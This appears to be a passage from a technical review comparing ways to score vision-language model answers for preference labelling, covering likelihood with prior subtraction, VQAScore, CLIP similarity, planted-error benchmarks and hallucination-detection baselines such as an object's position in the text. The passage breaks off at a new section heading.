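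Subtracting log-probabilities compares the probabilities by their ratio. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with one token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.85 without the visual evidence and another whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Both probabilities fall by 0.05, but the log-ratio is about 0.06 for the first token and 0.69 for the second, whose probability halves.

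A preference label also needs the sign of the difference. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) takes the absolute value of the same difference, because a large change in either direction indicates that the image influenced the answer. But an answer that becomes much less probable once the model receives the image is a good candidate for rejection, and the absolute value would count it as well supported.

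MASS, the score that Chung and colleagues propose, subtracts the whole prior and then averages over tokens:

$$\text{MASS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.38, so the average now picks the right answer. On the grey fruit test, MASS favoured the true colour for 19 of the 20 kinds.

However, averaging can penalise a longer answer even when it is faithful. Suppose there is a child beside the dog, so that the image contributes 6.5 to B instead of 4.6, while A stays at 5.0. Both answers are then faithful and B is more informative, but B's average is only 0.54 because the image contributes almost nothing to words such as "to" and "a". MASS would still choose A, although the corrected sum would favour B if it were not divided by length.

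### Estimating and tuning the correction

In principle, $P(y\mid q)$ is the answer's average probability over all images. Lin and colleagues approximate it for captions with a few images of random noise. On Winoground, three noise images worked slightly better than 1,000 images from the training data. Chung and colleagues use a single black image, and Shin removes the image tokens from the input. Shin warns that the model's output without an image is only a proxy for the true average, so the result is only analogous to mutual information. At the speed Qiu and colleagues estimate, adding a run without the image would increase the time to score 180,000 pairs from 40 A100 hours to up to 80.

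Subtracting the full prior does not always help, as Lin and colleagues' results with BLIP show:

| Test | Chance | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | Tuned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled captions | 20.0% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe, false details added | 50.0% | 91.0% | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Winoground, text score | 25.0% | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |

The Winoground text score counts an item as correct only if the scorer picks the right caption for both of the item's pictures. A scorer that always favours the more common caption gets one picture wrong and fails the item, which is why the correction helps on Winoground. On tests with shuffled captions, the correction removes the information that made the test easy.

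The SugarCrepe row is the closest to the dog pair, and its best setting is between no subtraction and full subtraction. One reason is that full subtraction inflates the scores of rare texts. Suppose "next to a pangolin" has a probability of one in ten million without the image and one in a million with it. The phrase is still very unlikely, but full subtraction gives it a score of 2.3, the natural log of the tenfold increase.

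Some correction may be necessary even when the texts being scored match the training data. Lin and colleagues had BLIP pick the right caption out of 1,000 for images from its own training set. Accuracy was 37.1% with the plain likelihood, 71.7% with full subtraction and 85.7% at a tuned $\alpha$ of 0.73. They suspect that the model assigns common texts a higher probability than their actual frequency justifies.

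Vision-language models nearly always write fluent answers, so there is little nonsense for the prior to filter out. A fairly large $\alpha$ probably suits these answers, but finding the right value requires pairs with trustworthy labels. Tuning $\alpha$ on even a small hand-checked sample would be better than assuming 0 or 1.

The correction can only remove errors that come from the prior. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations by whether the model writes the same token when a blank image replaces the real one. Methods that use the model's internal signals were good at detecting hallucinations that persisted with the blank image, but not necessarily the others. If a model mistakes a folded blanket for a child, the picture makes "child" more probable, so subtracting the prior favours the wrong answer.

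In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how common such cases are. They collected 6,400 answers from InternVL2.5-4B, a small open model, and scored each again with the image blanked out and with the question masked. Of the wrong answers, 69.0% did not depend on at least one of the two, and the remaining 31% depended on both.

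Shin also used the subtraction to steer LLaVA-1.5-7B's output. Accuracy on the hardest part of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, rose from 83.6% to 84.5%. In long captions, though, the method did not reduce hallucination and made one of the two CHAIR scores significantly worse. Labelling is a different use, but the caption result suggests caution about applying the correction to detailed descriptions.

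### Whether the answer addresses the question

An answer's likelihood depends on the question, but its CLIP similarity to the image does not. A vision-language model has learned that "What is the dog lying on?" calls for the name of a surface, so it should give "Grass" a much higher probability than a true remark about the dog's vest. Qiu and colleagues describe the two scores as complementary for this reason. The likelihood gap is large when one answer fits the question much better than the other, and the CLIP gap is large when one fits the picture much better.

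Because of the same dependence, the likelihood can score bare answers such as "Yes" and "No". It also depends on word order, since each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, and it can score answers far longer than CLIP's 77-token limit.

But in long answers, conditioning on earlier tokens can hide later errors. Once B has mentioned a child, "who is holding a ball" becomes a natural continuation. The first false detail lowers the score, but later details that build on it may lower it very little.

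He et al. also measure separately how well an answer fits the question. They replace the question's tokens with padding, score the same answer again and take the difference between the two scores, as they do for the image. The score of a true but irrelevant remark about the vest should drop only a little when the question is removed. This takes one more run of the model per answer.

### When the scorer also wrote the answer

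Scoring answers by their likelihood is circular when the scoring model also wrote them. A model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability. If it hallucinated a child, "child" probably had a high probability at that point, and the score uses that same probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so every token of a hallucination had the highest probability at its position.

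Labels made this way add no outside information, because the chosen answer is the one the model was already more likely to write. DPO then makes that answer even more likely. This could reduce occasional errors where the model is usually right, but it would strengthen any error the model makes consistently.

He et al. found a related problem in small InternVL models trained with rewards for agreement among their own sampled answers. Training turned 4,131 wrong answers into exact matches with the reference. In 72.3% of these cases, the original answer already contained the right words, and training only changed its form, for example from "A car" to "Car".

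Qiu and colleagues calculate likelihoods with the reference model, but their scores only weight pairs that already have labels. A poor score therefore gives a pair too much or too little influence but cannot reverse its label.

A model that scores another model's answers can still make the same errors. Many open models use similar vision encoders and training data, so they may misread the same pictures. They also tend to use similar wording. Ouali and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 captions into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. LLaVA gave the false version a higher likelihood than the original in 61 cases for invented objects, 76 for attributes and 119 for relations.

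Deng, Chen and Hooi recommend CLIP as an independent check. CLIP is not fully independent of LLaVA-1.5, which receives its images through a CLIP encoder, but using that same CLIP model to choose between candidate sentences still reduced hallucination. The encoder's output may therefore contain information that the language model does not use.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A vision-language model can also judge an answer directly. VQAScore, from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, puts the text into a question and reads off the probability of a single word:

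$$\text{VQAScore}(x,y)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid x,\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘}y\text{’? Please answer yes or no.”})$$

The method was still in use in 2026 as one part of *DEPICT* (2026), a score for how well generated images match their prompts.

VQAScore differs from response likelihood, though the same model can supply both. It measures how likely the model is to agree with an answer, rather than how likely it is to write that answer. VQAScore takes the answer as part of the input, so it doesn't sum or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens and needs no correction for length.

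The probability of "Yes" partly reflects how much the model favours that word in general. On one set of automatically written questions, LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "Yes" for 80% of those with the correct answer "No". Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" instead of the model's one-word answers reduces the problem. If the model says "Yes" to both dog answers, but with a probability of 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, the label is still right because A scores higher.

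Lin, Pathak and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground and EqBen, a similar benchmark, which allows a comparison with the likelihood results in Lin and colleagues' paper on language priors. These are the text scores, in per cent:

| Scorer | Winoground | EqBen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIPScore | 31.3 | 35.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, likelihood | 36.3 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, likelihood minus prior | 44.3 | 42.9 |
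| LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore | 60.0 | 59.3 |

With LLaVA-1.5, asking the model for a verdict works clearly better than the plain likelihood but barely better than subtracting the prior. Changing the model makes a bigger difference. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot affect how the model processes them. Lin, Pathak and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 so that the image and question can influence each other, and they attribute its higher scores to this design and to its strong language model.

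The standard VQAScore prompt has two weaknesses for labelling preference pairs. First, it leaves out the original question, so a bare "No" or "Grass" makes little sense inside it. Adding the question to the prompt, or rewriting the question and answer as a statement, should fix that. Second, it gives only one probability for the whole answer. If four sentences are true and the fifth mentions a child who isn't there, the probability of "Yes" may still be close to 1. Asking about each sentence separately would make the false one easier to catch, but would require one run per sentence.

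## Tests with errors planted in correct captions

The most direct way to test a scorer is to change one thing in a correct caption so that it no longer fits the picture, then count how often the scorer ranks the original higher. The change determines which caption is labelled wrong, and because the two captions share most of their words, differences in style or topic hardly affect the result.

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, built an early dataset of this kind from COCO captions. They replaced one noun with another from the same category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle", and the new noun always named an object that COCO's annotators had not marked in the image. Most images allowed several false captions, so they kept the one that a captioning model rated most probable. This makes the test especially hard for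 a likelihood scorer. People judged captions one at a time as correct or wrong, and the majority of three answers was right 92.9% of the time.

Hessel and colleagues ran CLIPScore on 32,000 FOIL pairs, and the original caption scored higher than the edited one in 87.2% of them. Choosing by length was right 50.2% of the time, so length didn't reveal which caption had been edited. Used as a labeller, CLIPScore would have swapped the labels in about one pair in eight. It probably falls further short of human accuracy than these figures suggest, because judging a caption by itself is harder than picking the better of two.

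### Relations, attributes and word order

FOIL tests whether CLIP can tell which objects are present. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ARO, a benchmark that keeps the objects in a caption but changes their relations or attributes. One part swaps the two objects in a relation, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes, so a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. The two parts contain more than 50,000 cases. CLIP was right in 59% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases, where chance is 50%.

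The results fit CLIP's known weakness with word order. But a high score on ARO doesn't prove that a scorer uses the picture, because many of the false captions are so absurd that a model can often reject them from the text alone. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) tested a captioning model with zeros in place of image features. It got 86.2% of the relation cases right, against 86.6% for the same design with images. Images helped more on attributes, raising accuracy from 83.7% to 88.9%.

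Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same problem in other benchmarks. They tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, a text-only model beat the best CLIP models.

Their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs based on COCO captions. ChatGPT wrote fluent false versions of the captions, and the researchers removed any that fit the image. They balanced the remaining pairs so that neither text-only model could beat chance. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for two CLIP models and people. ViT-L/14 is one of OpenAI's larger models, and ViT-bigG-14 is a later open model with 2.5 billion parameters.

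| Change to the caption | ViT-L/14 | ViT-bigG-14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 94.1 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Attribute replaced | 79.2 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Relation replaced | 65.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Two objects swapped | 60.2 | 62.2 | 99 |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.3 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Object added | 78.3 | 92.2 | 99 |
| Attribute added | 71.5 | 84.5 | 99 |

CLIP rarely misses a replaced object, partly because the prompt asked ChatGPT for a scene as different as possible from the original. It has much more trouble detecting replaced relations. If the answers in a dataset differed mainly in their relations, ViT-L/14 might get about a third of the labels wrong. The larger model is better at detecting most kinds of error, but only barely better with swapped objects.

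Lin and colleagues tested BLIP's likelihood on both benchmarks, with the real pictures and with random noise. These are their results, again in per cent, with chance at 50% throughout:

| Scorer | ARO relations | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe replace | SugarCrepe swap | SugarCrepe add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| BLIP, noise images only | 87.6 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
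| BLIP, likelihood | 89.1 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| BLIP, likelihood minus prior | 68.1 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |

Likelihood beats CLIP in every column, but the second row shows how much of likelihood's accuracy doesn't require the image. On ARO relations, the real image adds only 1.5 points. SugarCrepe was balanced against two other text-only models, but its captions still contain clues for BLIP. People wrote the original captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so BLIP may partly recognise the style of human captions.

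The last row subtracts the language prior, which removes most of that advantage. BLIP still beats CLIP in all five columns, so likelihood seems to use the picture better for these errors. The CLIP model here is the small ViT-B/32, and its size accounts for some of the difference, but probably not for the result on swaps, where even ViT-bigG-14 stays well below 85%.

### Added, removed and changed details

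CLIP's accuracy on false additions, such as the child in answer B, varies widely between tests. The test by Kargi and colleagues adds a false detail to a short correct phrase. CLIP scored the original higher in 40.2% of cases when the addition was a false object and in 27.8% when it was a false relation. On SugarCrepe, a CLIP model of the same size scored the original higher in 77.2% of cases with an added object.

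The starting text probably explains much of this difference. A phrase such as "a log" leaves most of the picture undescribed, so extra words can improve the match even when one of them is wrong. An added relation also names a second object, which may be in the picture. In one of Kargi and colleagues' examples, the false text describes elephants as away from a log when they are near it. Because the log is in the picture, mentioning it may raise the CLIP score more than "away from" lowers it.

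SugarCrepe starts from full captions, which already mention the main objects, so it is closer to most preference data, where both answers usually describe the scene. But if one answer is very short and the other is long and partly false, CLIP may well score the long one higher.

OHD-Caps makes the choice harder by offering many false captions at once. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, paired each of 1,500 test images with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. GPT-4 inserted one to three absent objects into 21 of the altered captions. Some were random, some were common in the dataset, and some often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For the other six, GPT-4 removed objects from the caption or, if the caption didn't mention them, changed another detail such as a colour.

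A scorer passes only if it ranks the correct caption above all 27 others, so random guessing would pass 3.6% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 passed 14.3% of the time, the CLIP ViT-L/14 version that LLaVA-1.5 uses passed 23.3%, and the best SigLIP model passed 39.6%. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher pairwise results, because a scorer that won each comparison 93% of the time, independently of the others, would beat all 27 only 14% of the time.

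The six captions with removals are also harder to interpret, because leaving out an object usually makes a caption less complete, not false. CLIP can therefore fail an item without giving a hallucinated caption the higher score.

On OHD-Caps, F-CLIPScore raised CLIP's accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2%. This gain of 39.6 percentage points, which Oh and Hwang report as 39.6%, was the same on the COCO and Flickr30k images. On NoCaps, whose images contain less familiar objects, accuracy rose by 34.2 points, from 12.4% to 46.6%.

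This test especially suits F-CLIPScore because most of the false captions contain extra nouns that match nothing in the picture. None of the altered captions is meant to add an object that is really there, so the test doesn't measure how often F-CLIPScore would reject an answer for including a true detail.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, scored each caption against its own image and 4,999 others, then noted where its own image ranked. To test the effect of planted errors, they took 37 captions they had checked by hand and had GPT-4o-mini write three versions with one wrong detail each. The mean rank worsened from 17.05 to 30.91, a statistically significant change.

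On average, a false detail weakens the match. But a rank of 31 out of 5,000 is still in the top 1%, so a caption with one error remains a very good match by CLIP rank. The reported test statistic also implies that the change in rank had a standard deviation of about 34 places, more than twice the average change, so some captions may have ranked better with the error. Kapur and colleagues warn that their measure is not a substitute for hallucination detection.

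### Encoders retrained on planted errors

Planted errors can also serve as training data. Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP on about 16,000 images with false captions from the same GPT-4 procedure. Accuracy on OHD-Caps rose from 14.3% to 82.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 23.3% to 88.8% for ViT-L/14. Training on only 160 images raised the larger model's accuracy from about 20% to 60%.

The model may have learned so quickly because CLIP already represents the objects and needs only a small adjustment. It may instead have learned to recognise how GPT-4 inserts objects into a sentence. Accuracy was equally high on NoCaps, so the improvement extends to unfamiliar objects, but GPT-4 wrote those errors too, so the result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

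Oh and Hwang found a sign of over-specialisation in the retrained CLIP. It tended to choose captions in which an object had changed, while the original CLIP tended to choose captions with added objects. For a picture of a woman and two children with a tennis racquet, the retrained model chose a caption about two dogs and a frisbee.

Hsieh and colleagues measured a similar effect with NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP on deliberately altered captions. A version trained on captions with swapped words scored 94.5% on a test that used the same swapping rules, while a CLIP model trained on the same images without the altered captions scored 68.8%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 76.2% and 70.8%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from learning to spot the artificial captions.

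The gains for CS-CLIP, Kargi and colleagues' retrained encoder, are better supported. Its accuracy was 76.4% when Qwen, the language model that wrote its training errors, also wrote the test errors. Accuracy fell to 67.2% when another model, Mistral, wrote the test errors, but CLIP scored only 28.6% on those. Kargi and colleagues also checked that CS-CLIP does not simply prefer shorter texts. In 58.2% of cases, it ranked a short phrase below a version with a true addition and above a version with a false one. This is more useful for labelling than rejecting additions in general.

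### Both scores on the same captions

Ouali and colleagues compared CLIP with likelihood before using CLIP to build their training set. They took 1,000 captions from the Detailed Caption dataset, which they chose for its high-quality labels. GPT-4 then wrote three false versions of each caption, one for each type of error.

The researchers kept only the false captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had rated as more likely than the originals, and calculated CLIP scores for those cases. Likelihood's overall accuracy follows from the number of failures:

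| Planted error | Likelihood failures per 1,000 | Likelihood accuracy | CLIP accuracy on those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61 | 93.9% | 83% |
| Attribute | 76 | 92.4% | at least 59% |
| Relation | 119 | 88.1% | at least 59% |

Ouali and colleagues take the last column as evidence that CLIP can provide a reliable training signal. The column does show that CLIP can correct many of LLaVA's mistakes about invented objects. The lower figure of 59% is much weaker evidence, because with 76 or 119 cases it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

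CLIP scored only the cases in which likelihood had failed, so the probe does not show that CLIP is the better scorer. On existence errors, CLIP corrected about 51 of the 61 failures. To match likelihood's overall accuracy, it would also have to be right in about 95% of the other 939 cases. None of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested was that accurate on added objects, although that test used different captions.

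The results are better evidence that the two scores complement each other. Both scores preferred the false caption in only about 10 of the 1,000 existence cases, and in at most about 31 attribute cases and 49 relation cases. Keeping only pairs on which the scores agree should therefore leave few wrong labels of this kind. Ouali and colleagues did not report CLIP's accuracy in the cases where likelihood was right, so we can't tell how many correct pairs this would discard.

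Likelihood's accuracy also depends on whether Ouali and colleagues summed or averaged the log-probabilities, because an invented object usually makes a caption longer. They do not say which they did, so the 93.9% is hard to compare with other results.

The source of the errors matters even more. GPT-4 chose the false details, and LLaVA might never have written many of them itself. Likelihood should be less accurate on LLaVA's own hallucinations, which tend to have high probabilities.

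For CLIP, the direction of the bias is less clear. The language models that wrote the errors for SugarCrepe and OHD-Caps worked from text alone, so a child they added to a caption need not resemble anything in the picture. A vision-language model's own error may start from something visible, like the folded blanket mistaken for a child, which could mislead CLIP too. But a vision-language model is unlikely to write that the grass is eating the horse, so tests with swapped words may exaggerate how many labels CLIP would get wrong in practice.

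## Tests on errors that models make themselves

The answers in preference data usually come from vision-language models, so a labeller mostly has to catch errors that a model made on its own. To test how well a score does this, researchers ask a model to describe images and compare the objects it mentions with those that people annotated in each image. An object without a match counts as hallucinated, and so does any sentence that mentions one. The researchers then calculate the AUROC, which measures how well each score separates hallucinated objects or sentences from the rest.

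Unlike the tests with planted errors, this design has no matched pairs, so anything that varies between pictures, or between the start and end of a description, can affect the result.

### Whole sentences

*Seeing is Believing*, the 2024 paper that introduced CLIP-Guided Decoding, compares CLIP similarity and likelihood most directly. Deng and colleagues had InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5, all built on 7-billion-parameter language models, each describe 1,000 COCO images and 1,000 NoCaps images of objects outside COCO's categories. They scored every sentence by its average log-probability per token and by its CLIP similarity to the image.

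In all three models, later sentences contained hallucinations more often. Early errors that lead to further ones can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues found the same trend when they counted only the first hallucination in each description.

CLIP similarity generally separated faithful from hallucinated sentences better than likelihood did on both datasets. The difference was largest in later sentences, where likelihood became less accurate and CLIP similarity remained accurate. One likely reason is that CLIP scores each sentence without the text before it, so an earlier error cannot make a later one look more plausible. Deng and colleagues plotted AUROC separately for each sentence position, so neither score could do better just by being lower for later sentences.

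CLIP similarity also changed proportionally less than likelihood between COCO and NoCaps, so a CLIP cut-off should carry over better to unfamiliar pictures.

### Choosing between a model's own sentences

CLIP-Guided Decoding uses the scores while the model is writing. It keeps up to three partial descriptions, samples three possible next sentences for each, and retains the best three of the nine results. For a partial description $c$ with $t$ sentences $s_1,\dots,s_t$, the score is

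$$F(c)=(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{avg}}(c)+\frac{\alpha}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\cos(v,t_i)$$

where $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average log-probability per token, $v$ is the image vector and $t_i$ is the vector of sentence $s_i$. Deng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 and used SigLIP as the encoder.

The high weight of 0.99 on CLIP similarity partly makes up for the different scales of the two scores. In the dog example, answer A has a CLIP similarity of 0.31 and an average log-probability of −0.50, while answer B has 0.29 and −0.45. A's CLIP similarity is 0.02 higher, but B's log-probability is 0.05 higher, so an equal mix would choose B. A scores higher overall only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.71. At 0.99, A leads by 0.019, almost the same as with CLIP alone.

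These choices resemble preference labelling more closely than the AUROC test does, because all the candidates describe the same picture. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained at least one hallucinated object. The near-domain NoCaps images are closer to COCO than the out-of-domain ones.

| How the model chose its sentences | COCO | NoCaps, near-domain | NoCaps, out-of-domain |
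|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without selection | 44.9 | 46.6 | 39.9 |
| Selection by likelihood | 45.1 | 44.7 | 41.7 |
| Selection by CLIP similarity | 29.5 | 34.3 | 29.9 |
| Selection by both, $\alpha=0.99$ | 29.7 | 33.3 | 28.8 |

Selecting by likelihood worked about as well as not selecting at all. Likelihood did much better on the objects GPT-4 planted, where its accuracy was 93.9%. This gap fits the concern that models already assign high probabilities to their own hallucinations. Selecting by CLIP similarity cut the hallucination rate by roughly a quarter to a third, and adding likelihood with a small weight made no consistent difference.

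Shorter descriptions do not explain much of the gain. On COCO, the average length fell from 80 words with greedy decoding to 77 with the combined score, and object coverage fell from 81.3% to 79.0%. The method did worse than greedy decoding on questions about spatial relations. Deng and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's weakness with relations.

### Single objects

CLIP did much worse in a test on individual objects. In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared three scores for the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned in descriptions of COCO images. Two of these were the probability the model had given the object's name when writing it and the CLIP similarity between the name and the image.

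For the remaining score, they gave the model the image again, asked it to describe any element in one word or phrase, and recorded the probability of the object's name. The input no longer includes the original description, so that description's wording can't make the name more probable. Unlike the correction that subtracts the language prior, this method does not adjust for how common a name is in general.

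| Score for each object | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability in the original description | 69% |
| CLIP similarity of the object's name | 68% |
| Probability as a one-word description | 85% |

Likelihood performs poorly in both studies, so their results differ mainly on CLIP. Testing whole sentences rather than single nouns may explain much of this difference. A false sentence often describes a whole scene, such as a child sitting beside a dog and holding a ball, and so resembles the captions on which CLIP was trained. With a single noun, there is less for CLIP to compare with the image. Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's result to the difficulty of handling several objects in one image.

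Scoring whole sentences has the opposite drawback for likelihood. If the probability of "child" is 0.1 instead of 0.5, its log-probability is 1.6 lower, but the average log-probability of a 20-token sentence falls by only 0.08, which ordinary variation in the other words can easily hide. Scoring the object alone avoids this problem, but likelihood still reached only 69%, so averaging is not its only weakness.

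Liu and colleagues also used the one-word probabilities to choose between complete descriptions. They averaged the probabilities over the objects in each of ten descriptions and picked the description with the highest average. This lowered the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 50.0% in its ordinary output to 28.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, the share fell from 35.6% to 16.6%. Choosing by the CLIP similarity of the object names worked less well.

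This is promising for labelling, because the method ranks several answers to the same request. But object coverage fell from 77.1% to 70.4% as the number of LLaVA's candidates rose from one to ten. A model asked for one word will probably name something prominent, so descriptions that leave out small things tend to get a higher average. F-CLIPScore has a similar bias.

### Position as a shortcut

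Hallucinations are so much more common late in a description that an object's position in the text is a good detector by itself. In 100 of LLaVA's descriptions, Liu and colleagues found that the hallucination rate was about ten times as high after the first fifth of the text as within it. The image also had much less influence on the model's predictions after the first fifth.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) measures how far this shortcut goes. It uses descriptions of 5,000 COCO images and scores each object at its first mention. The position score is simply the number of tokens before the object's name. The study also tests five methods that use a model's attention patterns or internal vectors. These are the AUROC values in per cent:

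| Model | Likelihood | Position | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 66.5 | 73.9 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

Position beats likelihood on every model, even though it uses no information about the picture or the words. Both are less useful on the last three models.

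Other detection results look less impressive beside this baseline. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) detects hallucinated objects by measuring how little of the model's attention goes to the image and how widely that attention is spread. The method reached an AUROC of 76.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, clearly better than scores based on output probabilities. But position alone reached 83.4% on the same model, although on a different sample of COCO images.

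The 85% for one-word probabilities is also only slightly above the position baseline. The one-word score is computed without the object's position, but the two may be related because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first, and these are also easier to recognise. Some of the 85% may therefore come from separating prominent objects from minor ones.

Position is also unreliable when the order of a description changes. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to begin with the smallest or least obvious things, hallucinations appeared much earlier. Position then did no better than likelihood, and two attention-based methods that depended on it fell to near chance.

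For preference pairs, a position rule would mostly choose the shorter answer. That could work surprisingly well if hallucination were the only criterion. When Song and colleagues limited LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens, 21.3% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 46.9% at a limit of 128. But training on the rule's labels would teach the model to say less, so a useful labeller has to do better than the rule on answers of similar length.

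### Errors that come from the text

The robustness study also compares the methods separately on language-based errors, which persist when a blank image replaces the real one, and on errors that depend at least partly on the image.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B's language-based errors, all five internal methods beat likelihood by a wide margin. On the image-dependent errors, likelihood was about as good as the best of them. Likelihood is therefore weak mainly when the preceding text makes the wrong object predictable.

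The likelihood score still depends on the picture. When the researchers recalculated it with the blank image and the same descriptions and labels, it detected hallucinations no better than chance. In the planted-error tests, by contrast, BLIP could identify many false captions from the text alone. A model's own hallucinations are fluent and plausible, so the text gives little evidence that they are false.

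Likelihood also contains information that the other methods miss. When the researchers added likelihood and a related measure of the model's uncertainty to a combination of position and the five internal methods, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 66% to 71%. This area summarises how well a detector finds hallucinations without too many false alarms.

The study did not include CLIP, but CLIP does not depend on the preceding text, so it should be less vulnerable to language-based errors. The results of Deng and colleagues are consistent with this, since CLIP's advantage was largest in the later sentences, where models rely more on what they have already written.

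### Damaged images

All these results come from ordinary photographs. In *ClipTTT*, Nath, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP similarity remains useful for poor-quality images. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the damaged images. For each description, they averaged the CLIP similarity over its sentences and multiplied the average by 100.

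Descriptions with higher average similarity scores contained fewer hallucinated words. The mean score was 23.7 for clean images and 22.5 for damaged ones. Damage could lower the score even if the description stayed the same, so Nath and colleagues also scored correct captions against the damaged images. Those scores stayed largely stable for most kinds of damage. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from worse descriptions.

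A clear trend across many images doesn't guarantee that CLIP will choose well among descriptions of a single image. For each image with severe zoom blur, the researchers sampled 16 descriptions and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. Of the chosen descriptions, 55.2% contained a hallucinated object, compared with 56.4% for ordinary greedy decoding. This comparison may understate what CLIP contributed, because random sampling often produces more hallucinations than greedy decoding. In Song and colleagues' tests on undamaged images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 56.0% with random sampling and 47.9% with greedy decoding.

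CLIP-Guided Decoding, which chooses sentence by sentence, did not help much either. Across all 15 kinds of image damage, it lowered the average rate from 55.6% to 54.9%, a far smaller drop than on clean images. Perhaps LLaVA produces few good sentences when the image is badly damaged, which would leave CLIP with little to choose from.

ClipTTT also trains the model on the chosen description. For each image, it makes 70 small updates to a set of added weights and periodically samples new candidates. This lowered the average rate across the 15 kinds of damage to 47.9%. Apparently, even a weak preference for better descriptions can add up over repeated rounds of selection and training.

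How the researchers calculated CLIP similarity also mattered. On zoom-blurred images, training with the sentence average gave a rate of 45.6%, compared with 49.4% when CLIP scored the whole description at once. The gains varied a lot between models. With the sentence average, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 42.4% to 35.4%, but the rates for InstructBLIP-7B and InternVL2-2B fell by half a percentage point or less.

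### What object labels miss

The labels in these tests cover only whether objects are present, so a sentence with a wrong attribute or relation still counts as faithful. This probably inflates CLIP's results, because CLIP is better at detecting wrong objects than wrong attributes or relations in the planted-error tests.

The tests can miss even invented objects, because the COCO labels cover only 80 categories and Deng and colleagues used 90 broad categories for NoCaps. For example, a made-up lantern would not count as a hallucination on COCO, which has no lantern category. The labels also don't cover number, so a description can mention a second person who isn't there without penalty as long as the picture contains one person.

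Other errors come from matching words without their context. The robustness study gives the example of a model's output that describes an empty park as a good place for people to enjoy the sun. CHAIR flags "people" as a hallucination, although the output doesn't state that anyone is there. CHAIR also treats "orange" as a fruit when the word describes a colour, so the researchers excluded it from their main results.

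The most serious problem may be real objects that annotators left out. Feng and colleagues found that over 55% of CHAIR's flags on LLaVA-1.5's captions were wrong. Suppose 55% of the flagged objects in Liu and colleagues' test were also real, and had the same distribution of scores as other real objects. Even a perfect scorer would then rank real objects above the wrongly flagged ones only half the time. It would always rank them above the 45% that were truly absent, so its AUROC would be 72.5%.

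The one-word score reached 85%, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The labels may have been more accurate than in Feng and colleagues' sample. Or the score may also be low for real objects that annotators tend to overlook, such as small things in the background. In that case, some of its apparent accuracy would come from matching mistakes in the labels, and preference pairs labelled this way would teach a model to leave out true details.

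## Agreement with the labels in existing preference datasets

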